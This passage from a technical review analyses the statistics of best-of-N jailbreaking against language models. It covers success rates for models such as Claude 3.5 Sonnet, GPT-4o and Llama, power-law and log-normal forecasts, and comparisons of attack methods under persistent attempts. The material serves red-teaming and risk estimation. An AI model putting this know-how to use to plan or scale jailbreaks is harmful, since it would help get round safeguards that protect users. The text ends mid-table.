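They say the same of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. But Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, write that this model's −log(ASR@N) fell faster than any power law, because the model answered every request within the budget. The two accounts may differ because one uses counts from before the manual review and the other uses counts from after it. If so, the shape of a curve near 100% can depend on a handful of disputed answers. Biroli finds that b drifts upwards as N grows, so no single power law fits the whole curve.

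### A worked example with two points

Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates are enough to calculate a and b. At 100 attempts the rate was 41%, and −log(0.41) is 0.892. At 10,000 attempts it was 78%, and −log(0.78) is 0.248. A hundredfold increase in attempts divided the negative log by about 3.6. Since 100^b = 3.6, b is about 0.28 and a is about 3.2.

This table compares the resulting formula with the measured rates:

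| Attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 33.9% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 41% (used for the fit) |
| 250 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 56.6% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| 7,200 | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | 78% (used for the fit) |
| 100,000 | not measured | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | not measured | 93% |

The agreement is very good, but slightly less impressive than it looks. All the measured rates come from reshuffling and averaging the same set of runs, so they had to form a smooth curve, and a smooth curve can deviate only so much between two fixed points.

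The last two rows are only an illustration, since no one made a million attempts. To get from 10,000 attempts to a million, the formula divides 0.248 by 3.6 again, which gives 0.069 and a success rate of about 93%. Of the 35 requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not answered after 10,000 attempts, about 11 would still be unanswered. The reshuffling suggests that the true rate at 100 attempts was lower than 41%. If so, the line would be steeper and the forecast success rate higher.

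### Predicting ten times further ahead

A power law is better tested on results that were not used to fit it. Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, and 4.6 overall.

For the six text models in the table, the success rate rose by an average of 15 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. A forecast of no growth after 1,000 attempts would therefore have been off by about three times as much as the power law's forecast.

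However, the forecasts were consistently too low for the models where the attack succeeded most. For GPT-4o, the forecast was five percentage points too low, which matters because only 11% of requests remained unanswered at the end of the test, compared with the 16% the forecast implied. Underestimating the attack is also more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it, because the developer would expect the model to resist attacks better than it does.

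The main cause seems to be the requests that a model did not answer within the first 1,000 attempts. The reshuffling treats their chance of success as zero, however many attempts the attacker makes. But some may have a chance of one in 2,000 or one in 5,000 per attempt, and the model will answer many of those before the attacker reaches 10,000 attempts.

Hughes and colleagues tried to correct this by giving each unanswered request a small chance of success. They drew it at random from between the lowest chance they had estimated for any answered request and about a thirtieth of that. The error shrank from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

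But they had chosen the width of the range to fit a run on GPT-4o mini, and it did not fit more resistant models. For image attacks, the corrected forecast was 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A forecast for a large attack therefore depends heavily on a guess about the requests that have not yet succeeded, and the right guess can differ between models.

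### New variations and repeated answers

Hughes and colleagues removed the random variations and the model's own randomness in turn to see how much each contributed.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" compared varied requests with the same requests sent 500 times each in their original wording at temperature one. The varied requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature zero, repeating the original wording barely raised the success rate for most models.

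Then they kept the variations but set the temperature to zero. The success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the input therefore accounts for most of the attack's success on some models, while on others the attack also relies on randomness in the answers.

It is less clear why these variations work. Hughes and colleagues suggest that they make the model's possible answers much more diverse, so a harmful one turns up sooner. They looked for a connection between the kind of variation and the content of the request, and found none. When they gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful variations, the models could not identify what distinguished them.

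A variation that works once may fail when it is sent again. When the researchers resent each successful variation 100 times at temperature one, it drew a harmful answer about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Elsewhere they give a figure of about 20% for all three together. Among the text models, the average ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, a variation tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever.

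Hughes and colleagues correctly conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover dependable harmful patterns, but 30% is still far above the chance that a new variation of a difficult request will work. If a request took 500 attempts, a typical variation of it probably works well under 1% of the time. So most variations of a request seem to have almost no chance of working, while a few seem to have a good one.

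Biroli found more direct evidence of this by drawing many answers to each variation. A simple statistical model used the language model's internal state after it had processed the prompt, but before it generated any of its answer, to predict each variation's chance of success. These predictions accounted for 69% of the differences between variations of the same request. Most of the variations were made by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, but a smaller test with altered characters gave broadly similar results.

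According to Biroli, sampling a few more answers to the same variation of a prompt helps about as much as trying new variations, but further answers help less. This fits the results of Hughes and colleagues, since an attacker who keeps repeating one input has the same chance of success on every attempt.

### Requests that are hard for every model

Requests also differ in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by how many attempts each one took, with the unanswered ones tied for last, and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. For most pairs of models, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8.

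This is close to the highest value one could expect, since even repeated runs on the same model disagree. When the researchers repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random choices, the rankings had correlations of only 0.78 and 0.86. One run gives a noisy measure of difficulty, because a hard request may get an early answer by luck. Most of the disagreement between two models may therefore be noise.

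The model with circuit breaking was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Its defence seems to protect against a different set of requests, which an average success rate would not show.

Mostly the same requests are hard across models, but a request could take a handful of attempts against one model and thousands against another. A tester therefore can't apply one model's number to another.

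Within a single run, the number of attempts needed to get a first harmful answer was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis. Based on the averaged curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 22% of all requests got their first harmful answer between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and another 15% between 1,000 and 10,000. Böhme and Falk's simulated bugs had a similar spread.

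## The one formula that gives both curves

A fuzzer looks for many bugs and a jailbreaker tries many requests, so both laws describe a total over many targets. Böhme and Falk added up the same formula as Hughes and colleagues. The two teams got different curves because probabilities are distributed differently across bugs than across requests, and because they plotted different quantities.

### The shared sum

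Suppose a random input triggers bug number i with probability p_i. After n inputs, a blackbox fuzzer has found that bug with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over all the bugs gives the expected number found:

expected bugs found = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ].

Böhme and Falk base their analysis on this equation. It holds even if one input can trigger two bugs, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

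For jailbreaks, let p_i be the chance that one random variation of request i gets a harmful answer. With R requests on the list, the expected share answered within N attempts each is

ASR@N = (1/R) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

The only change is dividing the sum by R to get an average. Böhme and Falk plotted the sum against the logarithm of n. Hughes and colleagues plotted the negative logarithm of the average, with both axes logarithmic.

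Mathematicians know this sum from the occupancy problem, in which someone throws balls at boxes of different sizes and counts the boxes that hold at least one ball. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) explain in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* that the long-run growth of this count depends on how the probabilities approach zero, which here means the left tail, where the rarest bugs and the hardest requests are.

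One fuzzing input can trigger any bug in the program, so n inputs count as n attempts at every bug. But a jailbreak attempt targets only one request, so N attempts at each of 159 requests can mean up to 159 × N attempts in total.

The averaging also has to come after the formula is applied to each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that putting the average p into the formula does not generally give the average success rate. Suppose a model answers one request on 10% of attempts and another on one attempt in 10,000. After 100 attempts each, the first is almost certain to have an answer and the second has a 1% chance, so ASR@100 is about 50%. Putting the average p, about 5%, into the formula gives 99%. The error is always an overestimate, because an easy request pulls up the average p but counts as only one success however often the model answers it.

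### How exponentials add up to a power law

If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. If p is 1%, this chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. But the share of requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not answered fell only from 37% after 1,000 attempts to 22% after 10,000.

To explain this mismatch, Schaeffer and colleagues first plotted the curves for individual requests and found that each fell exponentially. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shape comes largely from their formula, which calculates each curve from the numbers of attempts and successes and treats all attempts as interchangeable. The design of the attack is a better reason to expect exponentials, because every attempt is a fresh random draw.

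Their explanation is that the list contains requests of very different difficulty. Imagine a long list on which half the requests have a p of 1/10, a quarter have 1/100, an eighth have 1/1,000, and so on. The table shows how much of the whole list each group still contributes to the unanswered requests:

| p | Share of the list | Unanswered after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
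| 1/10 | 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/100 | 25% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 1/10,000 | 6.25% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 1/100,000 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Smaller | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **32.9%** | **16.5%** | **8.2%** |

Every row falls exponentially once N passes 1/p, but the total only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent b of about 0.30. After N attempts, the unanswered requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Making ten times as many attempts gets answers to the easiest remaining group, which makes up half of the unanswered requests.

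### The theorem

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let f(p) be the density of requests, so that the share with p in a narrow band is f(p) times the band's width. They showed that −log(ASR@N) follows a power law with exponent b at large N if, and under mild conditions only if, f(p) is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero.

The exponent b − 1 describes the same pattern as the table. Under this density, the share of requests in a tenfold band of p is proportional to p^b, so with b at 0.30, each band holds half as many requests as the next easier one. A band's width is proportional to p, so the density is proportional to p^b divided by p, or p^(b−1).

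To prove the "if" direction, write the unanswered share as an integral over all values of p:

unanswered share = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, requests with p far above 1/N contribute almost nothing, since the model has almost certainly answered them. Only the left tail matters. There, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for some constant C. Now measure p in units of 1/N by setting u = Np. Each p becomes u/N and dp becomes du/N, so all the factors of N come out in front:

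unanswered share ≈ C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du.

The remaining integral runs from zero to infinity and no longer contains N. Its value is Γ(b), which is about 3 when b is 0.3. The unanswered share is therefore about C × Γ(b) × N^(−b). As the success rate approaches 100%, −log(ASR@N) becomes nearly equal to the unanswered share, so it follows the same power law.

For the "only if" direction, suppose the unanswered share falls as A × N^(−b). Since the unanswered requests are mainly those with p below about 1/N, the share of requests with p below any small value x must be roughly proportional to x^b. The density is the slope of that share, so it is roughly proportional to x^(b−1). This argument is imprecise for requests with p close to 1/N, only some of which the model has answered. Schaeffer and colleagues handle them by substituting u = Np again. The integral of e^(−u) f(u/N) must then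 be proportional to N^(1−b), so a density that behaves smoothly near zero must be close to (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1) there.

They have to assume that the density does not oscillate wildly near zero and that no request has a p of exactly zero. If some requests did, the model would never answer them, and the success rate would level off below 100%.

If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the density is constant, so b is 1 and the integral gives an unanswered share of exactly 1/(N + 1). If p is instead equally likely to take any value between 0.01 and 1, every attempt has at least a 1% chance of success, so the unanswered share eventually falls exponentially.

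### Evidence for the tail, and Llama 3 8B

The theorem concerns the limit as p approaches zero, which no experiment reaches. Hughes and colleagues made at most 10,000 attempts per request, so they could hardly distinguish a p of one in a million from one in a billion.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied the part of the distribution that the data cover. Besides the 159 harmful requests, they used 128 mathematics problems that the Pythia family of small language models had attempted 10,000 times each. They estimated p for every request and problem, then fitted smooth distributions with a power-law left tail. The fits were good once they allowed for a maximum p well below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1.

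Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from the fitted distribution and from the slope of the success curve. The two estimates agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for the jailbreaks. They suspect the difference arose because Hughes and colleagues stopped each attack after a success, which leaves only a rough estimate of p for each request. Both estimates use the same attempts, so their agreement can't show that the tail continues in the same way below 1/10,000.

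For text jailbreaks, the fitted b ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. If the theorem's tail holds, about 55% of Gemini's requests with p below any small value have p below a tenth of that value, compared with about 32% for GPT-4o mini. In the mathematics data, b rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, so extra attempts cut the remaining failures faster for larger models.

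Schaeffer and colleagues explain that Llama 3 8B did not follow the pattern because it had no such tail. It answered every request within the budget, so p was not especially small even for its hardest request. Once N is much larger than 1/p for the hardest request, only that request contributes much to the unanswered share, which then shrinks exponentially.

But every finite list has a hardest request, so with 159 requests a power law can't continue much beyond the point where the model is expected to leave one request (0.6% of the list) unanswered. Llama 3 8B looks more like the first model to reach that point than an exception. Biroli similarly argues that the switch to exponential growth reported in other jailbreak experiments is consistent with a finite list of requests and doesn't require a different law. His own model has a left tail that thins out faster than any power of p, so even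 an endless list would not give an exact power law.

### Deriving the fuzzing law

In the example that gave a power law, each tenfold band of p held half as many requests as the one before. Böhme and Falk's simulated bugs have a "log-uniform" distribution, in which each tenfold band holds about the same number of bugs.

Let c be the number of bugs for every factor of e (about 2.7) in p, from the most likely bug, p_max, down to the rarest, p_min. For small p, the chance of having found a bug is close to 1 − e^(−np). The slope of this chance against ln n, the natural logarithm of n, is np × e^(−np). It is close to zero for bugs that the fuzzer has almost certainly found or almost certainly missed, and largest for those with p around 1/n. Adding up the slopes of all the bugs, again with u = np, gives

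slope of the total against ln n = c × ∫ e^(−u) du = c × [e^(−n × p_min) − e^(−n × p_max)].

The integral runs from n × p_min to n × p_max. When n is far above 1/p_max and far below 1/p_min, the bracket is close to 1 and the slope is c. This gives Böhme and Falk's law for new bugs, in which each doubling of n finds c × ln 2 new bugs, the number of bugs per factor of two in p.

The formula also shows when the law stops holding. As n approaches 1/p_min, the first term in the bracket begins to fall. Once n is several times 1/p_min, the fuzzer has found nearly everything, and doubling n again adds almost nothing.

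The power law also turns into the fuzzing law as b goes to zero. For small b, n^(−b) is close to 1 − b × ln n. If the share not yet found is A × n^(−b), the share found is about 1 − A + A × b × ln n, which is a straight line when plotted against ln n. With b at 0.01 and n at 1,000, the approximation gives 0.931 for n^(−b), and the exact value is 0.933. With b at 0.3 and the same n, the approximation fails, giving a negative number where the exact value is 0.126.

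The slope of this line shrinks with b, so finding one bug per doubling at a smaller b requires a program with more bugs. At b = 0, an even spread that continued forever would contain infinitely many bugs, so any real program must have a rarest bug, where the line ends.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed the log-uniform distribution, which they called "reciprocal", and listed it among those that do not produce a power law. Their result applies when N is far beyond 1/p_min and only the hardest requests remain. It is compatible with a common account of both curves because Böhme and Falk's straight line appears at smaller N.

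Rare bugs can also outnumber common ones. In Zhao and Liu's model of the video tool ffmpeg, each tenfold range of p contains about 2.8 times as many bugs as the next more likely range. This corresponds to a b of about −0.45, and the number of bugs found grows as n^0.45. Gnedin and colleagues show that when balls are thrown into an infinite number of boxes, the number of occupied boxes always grows more slowly than the number of balls. The number of bugs found therefore grows more slowly than the number of attempts, however many rare bugs there are.

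### Thirty-two flaws

Consider a program with 32 flaws. A random attempt triggers the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on down to 1/2³², which is about one in 4.3 billion. The shared sum gives the following results:

| Attempts | Expected flaws found | The same, as ASR@N | −log(ASR@N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 12% | 2.15 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 22% | 1.52 |
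| 1,000 | 10.3 | 32% | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 43% | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 53% | 0.64 |
| 1 million | 20.3 | 63% | 0.46 |
| 100 million | 26.9 | 84% | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 31.9 | 99.7% | 0.003 |

A thousand attempts find about 10 flaws and a million find about 20. Each doubling of attempts adds about one flaw, because it gives every flaw the chance of being found that the next likelier flaw had before, so nearly all the terms cancel when the old total is subtracted from the new one. Bogachev, Gnedin and Yakubovich do this subtraction for an infinite series of halving probabilities in *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* and get a gain of 1 − e^(−n), which is almost exactly one. (They let the number of attempts vary randomly around n, which makes the algebra easier.) With only 32 flaws, the gain is e^(−n/2³²) − e^(−n), which stays close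 to one until n nears 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

In their calculation, the expected gain from doubling the number of attempts also equals the variance of the number of flaws found. If each doubling finds about one more flaw, the variance is about one, however long the campaign. Someone who makes a thousand attempts at these 32 flaws will usually find between 9 and 12. The expected total is therefore a good guide to a single campaign here, although which of the borderline flaws turn up depends on luck.

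The same numbers apply to best-of-N jailbreaking if we replace the flaws with requests. A model answers the easiest request half the time and the hardest once in 4.3 billion attempts. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts at each request, ASR@N is 32%, and with a million it is 63%.

Hughes and colleagues would have plotted the last column. Between 100 and 100,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts divides its value by 1.33 or 1.34. On their axes, this stretch would look like a power law with b of about 0.13, although the flaws are spread evenly and have no power-law tail with that exponent. The line bends downwards only later, as the success rate approaches 100%.

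A straight stretch on a jailbreak graph is therefore not enough to identify the tail. An even spread looks most like a power law when the success rate is around 37%, whereas the theorem describes what happens near 100%. In Hughes and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose by 19 and then 20 percentage points over two tenfold increases in attempts. The fuzzing law would predict about the same rise, but a power law with b at 0.25 also fits well. At a million attempts, the fuzzing law would give 90% and the power law 80%. GPT-4o mini's results are less ambiguous because its rate rose by 21 points and then by only 10, which an even spread would fit only if it were already running out of requests.

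### The cost of the next discovery

The exponential in fuzzing and the power law in jailbreaking relate different quantities, so the exponential isn't necessarily worse for an attacker, even though exponentials outgrow powers. In fuzzing, the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of bugs found. In jailbreaking, the share of requests still unanswered falls as a power of the number of attempts. A fair comparison has to use the same measure for both, such as how many more attempts the next discovery takes.

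Under the fuzzing law, the total number of bugs found after n attempts grows as c × ln n, so each further attempt finds about c/n new bugs. The number of attempts needed to find the next bug is therefore proportional to n. In the 32-flaw example, finding one more takes about as many attempts as the whole campaign so far.

For the jailbreak law, let U be the number of requests still unanswered after N attempts each. Near a success rate of 100%, U falls as N^(−b), so one more attempt at each request reduces it by about bU/N. The next answer then takes N/(bU) more attempts per request. Because U is shrinking, this number grows as N^(1+b). By this measure, the attacker's work grows faster under the power law than under the "exponential" law.

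According to the formula fitted to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates, an attacker who has made 100 attempts at each request needs about six more at each to get one further answer. After 10,000 attempts at each, the attacker needs about 1,200 more. That is about 190 times as many, compared with 100 times under the fuzzing law. Growth in proportion to N^(1+b) would give about 360 times, but it applies only when the success rate is close to 100%.

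Both laws give the same scaling if the attacker drops each request once the model has answered it and counts every attempt. The next discovery takes N/(bU) attempts on each of the U remaining requests, or N/b in total, so the total is proportional to N under both laws. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would take about 580 attempts at the earlier point and 41,000 at the later one. The scaling is N^(1+b) instead of N when we count attempts per request rather than total attempts.

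An attacker who wants one particular bug, or an answer to one particular request, needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This average doesn't rise as the attacker succeeds on other targets. An attacker who keeps looking for new targets needs more and more attempts for each one, because the attacker hits the easy ones first.

### Flaws, requests and answers

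What an attacker gains from more attempts also depends on what counts as a success.

When a fuzzer counts distinct flaws in one program, each term in the sum represents a flaw that a programmer can fix. Nobody knows how many terms there are, so a tester can report that she found ten flaws but not what percentage of the total that is.

A success rate is measured on a fixed list of requests that somebody chose, so the exponent b depends on both the model and the list. Doubling the list by adding requests that the model always answers on the first attempt would halve the unanswered share at every N without changing b. Adding many very hard requests could change b as well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the choice of list may help explain the power law, since benchmark designers look for problems that vary in difficulty but are neither too easy nor too hard. They also suspect that researchers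 pay more attention to tidy patterns.

An answered request also does not correspond to a distinct flaw. The 124 successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet might come from one general weakness or a hundred separate ones, and the success rate would be the same. A repair could also change p for many requests at once, while fixing one bug usually leaves most of the others unchanged.

Some of Böhme and Falk's results use a fixed list, the 25 known vulnerabilities in Google's test suite. Dividing the number found by 25 turns their graph into a graph of ASR@N. The graph's straight line therefore can't result from counting bugs instead of requests.

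Counting every harmful answer makes a much bigger difference, because N attempts at a request produce N × p harmful answers on average, and this number never levels off. In the 32-flaw example, the probabilities add up to almost exactly one, so a million attempts trigger flaws about a million times. About half of these trigger the first flaw, and only about 20 different flaws appear. An attacker who wants a lot of harmful text, and doesn't much care which requests it answers, can therefore keep producing it without needing more attempts per harmful answer.

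Hughes and colleagues give a 20% success rate for resending a variation that has already worked. At that rate, another answer to the same request takes around five attempts on average, even if the first took thousands. The formula 1/p assumes a new random variation on each attempt, so it gives the right average for the first answer but greatly overestimates the attempts needed for later ones.

An attacker might also want one harmful answer to anything on the list. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts at one randomly chosen request from attempts that each use a new random request. In the second case, every attempt has the same chance of success, the average p, so this is the only case where the average can correctly be used in the formula. The chance that every attempt fails then falls exponentially,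 not as a power law. With the 32 requests above, the average p is 1/32. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen request all fail 78% of the time, compared with 4% when each attempt uses a new random request.

Whatever unit is counted, an attacker who is ten times as fast reaches any given result in a tenth of the time. The number of attempts needed for each further success rises when counting distinct flaws or requests on a list, whatever the exact spread of p, but not when counting single answers. The 100% ceiling applies only to a list of known length, and b has to be measured again for each different list.

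## How far measured success rates can be extrapolated

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each request on a list and gets harmful answers to some of them. Her success curve stops at N = 100, but an attacker may make 10,000 attempts. How much further the curve rises depends on the requests that have not yet succeeded, and she cannot measure p, the chance of success per attempt, for those requests. Researchers therefore assume a shape for the distribution of p, fit it to their results, and calculate the rest of the curve. They disagree about the shape, and different choices give very different predictions far beyond the tested range.

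### Forecasts from a Beta distribution

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which Feng, Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, introduces a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that p varies across requests as a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

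A small α puts many requests near zero, and a large β leaves few near one. When p is small, the factor containing β is close to 1. What remains is the power-law tail in Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, with α in place of b. At large N, the unanswered share is therefore close to

1 − ASR@N = C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

To find α and β with SABER, the tester counts how many of her n attempts at each request succeeded, then chooses the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. A request that failed in all 100 attempts is then treated as having some small, unknown p. Estimating each p by dividing the count by n would give that request a p of zero, as Hughes and colleagues' reshuffling does.

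The version of SABER that usually worked best takes only α from this fit and starts from the success rate the tester measured:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. For example, random text variations jailbroke GPT-4.1-mini on about 77% of requests within 100 attempts, which left 23% unanswered. The fitted α was 0.37, so ten times as many attempts should multiply the unanswered share by 10^(−0.37), or about 0.43. That predicts about 10% unanswered after 1,000 attempts, or a success rate of about 90%. The measured rate was 92.6%.

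The full test used the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes and colleagues. It combined three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges, for twelve set-ups in total. In each, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates up to N = 1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, forecast the success rate at N = 1,000, and repeated this five times. The anchored estimator was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method of dividing each count by n.

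The naive method is a weak baseline, though. It estimates p as at least 1% for any request that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, which makes success within 1,000 attempts almost certain, and as zero for any request that never succeeded. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the same as the rate measured at 100, and its error of 12.04 points is roughly how much the success rate grew. SABER predicted most of that growth.

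The remaining errors are mostly underestimates, with SABER's forecast below the true rate in nine of the twelve set-ups and above it in only two. The largest gap was six points, between a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%, so the unanswered share was 11.4% instead of the predicted 17.5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to later work. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low for the models their attack succeeded on most.

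Feng and colleagues also tested whether a Beta distribution fits the counts. Nine of the twelve set-ups passed, and the others tended to have too many requests with a p near zero or near one. A pass is fairly weak support for a long forecast. With 159 requests and limited attempts, the test can reject a shape that is clearly wrong in the middle, but the data contain little information about the left tail, which determines the success rate at large N.

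### Straight lines and where to spend the attempts

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why extending a straight line on logarithmic axes, as Hughes and colleagues did, often gives inaccurate predictions. An ordinary line fit treats the points as independent and equally noisy, but they all come from the same attempts and some are noisier than others.

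Even a precisely fitted line can extrapolate badly, because a power law normally holds only at large N and the early part of the curve may follow a different slope. Suppose the unanswered share is 0.95 × N^(−0.5) + 0.05 × N^(−0.1). It falls from 100% after one attempt to about 13% after 100. Extending that line to a million attempts predicts 0.2% unanswered, but the formula gives 1.4%, because the second term shrinks so slowly that it eventually becomes the larger one. In this example the line overestimates the attacker's success, whereas forecasts for real models have more often underestimated it.

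Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, and they suggest spending more attempts on the hardest requests, because a forecast at large N changes little if an easy request has a p of 25% or 75%. In a simulation where one request had a p of 1 in 10,000 and the rest were between 10% and 30%, concentrating attempts on the hard one helped a great deal. In their real data, they found it hard to separate this benefit from that of the better method of fitting.

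Feng and colleagues seem to advise the opposite. In their simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, even five or ten attempts per request, about 800 in all, gave average errors of around three points. But such shallow testing works only if the Beta shape is right, because the formula then ties the number of very hard requests to the number of moderately hard ones. A tester who doubts the shape has to test the hard requests directly, which takes many attempts at each.

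### How many attempts a target rate takes

A tester may want to know how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, τ. Rearranging the anchored estimator gives

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts would reach a 95% success rate. For random text variations against Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicted 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. With α at 0.81, halving the share of unanswered requests takes about 2.35 times as many attempts, so the prediction implies that roughly a tenth of requests were still unanswered after 200. In two other cases, the formula predicted 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

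These are good results over a short distance, since none of the true numbers was more than two and a half times the size of the test. Over longer distances, the answer is very sensitive to α. Suppose the attacker wants to cut the unanswered share to a tenth of its present size. If α is 0.30, this takes about 2,200 times as many attempts, and if α is 0.25, it takes 10,000 times as many. A small error in α that would barely move a forecast success rate can change the forecast number of attempts several times over. (At one point, Feng and colleagues write that a small α can make the required number surprisingly modest, but their formula implies the opposite.)

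The target may also be unreachable if some requests have a p of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues give a variant of their law with an extra parameter for the share of such requests. If that share were 6%, no attacker could reach 95% with this method. But a tester can't distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a billion in her data, which makes the extra parameter hard to estimate.

The value of α also explains how one attack can overtake another. In an attack called ADV-LLM, a trained model writes text to append to the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it did better than random text variations on a single attempt. By 15 attempts the order had reversed, and at 1,000 the random variations had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted distributions imply that the average success rate per attempt was 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random variations, but that α was only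 0.16 for ADV-LLM, compared with 0.37. Many requests were very easy for ADV-LLM, but more requests were nearly impossible for it than for the random variations. A developer who ranks attacks by first-attempt success would therefore prepare for the wrong one if real attackers are persistent.

### A curve that keeps getting steeper

Biroli, whose paper appeared in September 2026, disputes that there is a fixed exponent to estimate. His model borrows from the physics of particles that need a random kick to get over a barrier. The chance that one answer to one variation of a request is harmful is

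e^(−A − B/T),

where T is the temperature setting. A is the request's own resistance, and B is an extra barrier that differs at random from one variation to the next. Averaging over the variations gives the request's p. Across requests, A follows a bell curve, and the logarithm of p then comes close to following one too. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a log-normal distribution.

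A log-normal distribution has a thinner tail than a Beta distribution, whose tail follows a power law. In a power-law tail, the share of requests above a given difficulty falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in difficulty. In a log-normal tail, that factor grows with each increase, so very hard requests are rarer and the exponent rises as N grows.

The table shows how much this can matter. The log-normal column uses the distribution Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Biroli counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was. The power-law column matches the log-normal column at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts and keeps the same exponent beyond that.

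| Attempts per request | Unanswered, log-normal | Unanswered, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

After 10,000 attempts, the model had left 43 of 400 requests (11%) unanswered, so the log-normal fits well there. At a million attempts, the log-normal and power-law forecasts differ by a factor of ten. An attacker would get the last few answers more easily than a power law predicts.

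Biroli measured the exponent directly. For a smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. That result depends on a lenient judge, Granite Guardian, which produced many false positives. The 7-billion-parameter model, scored by a stricter judge, gives better evidence. Its exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The log-normal model predicted 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points.

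An exponent that rises at first is consistent with a Beta distribution, under which the exponent at N attempts is about α × N/(N + β) and levels off at α once N is much larger than β. But the measured exponent was still rising at 3,000 attempts, which is evidence against a Beta distribution. A rise like this would also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

### Forecasts to 10,000 attempts

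Biroli fitted the log-normal model, a Beta distribution and a straight-line power law to results with up to 100 variations of each request, and tested them against a separate run with 10,000. The table shows the typical factor by which each model's forecast of the share of requests still unanswered was off between 100 and 10,000 attempts, where 1 means no error.

| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
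|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
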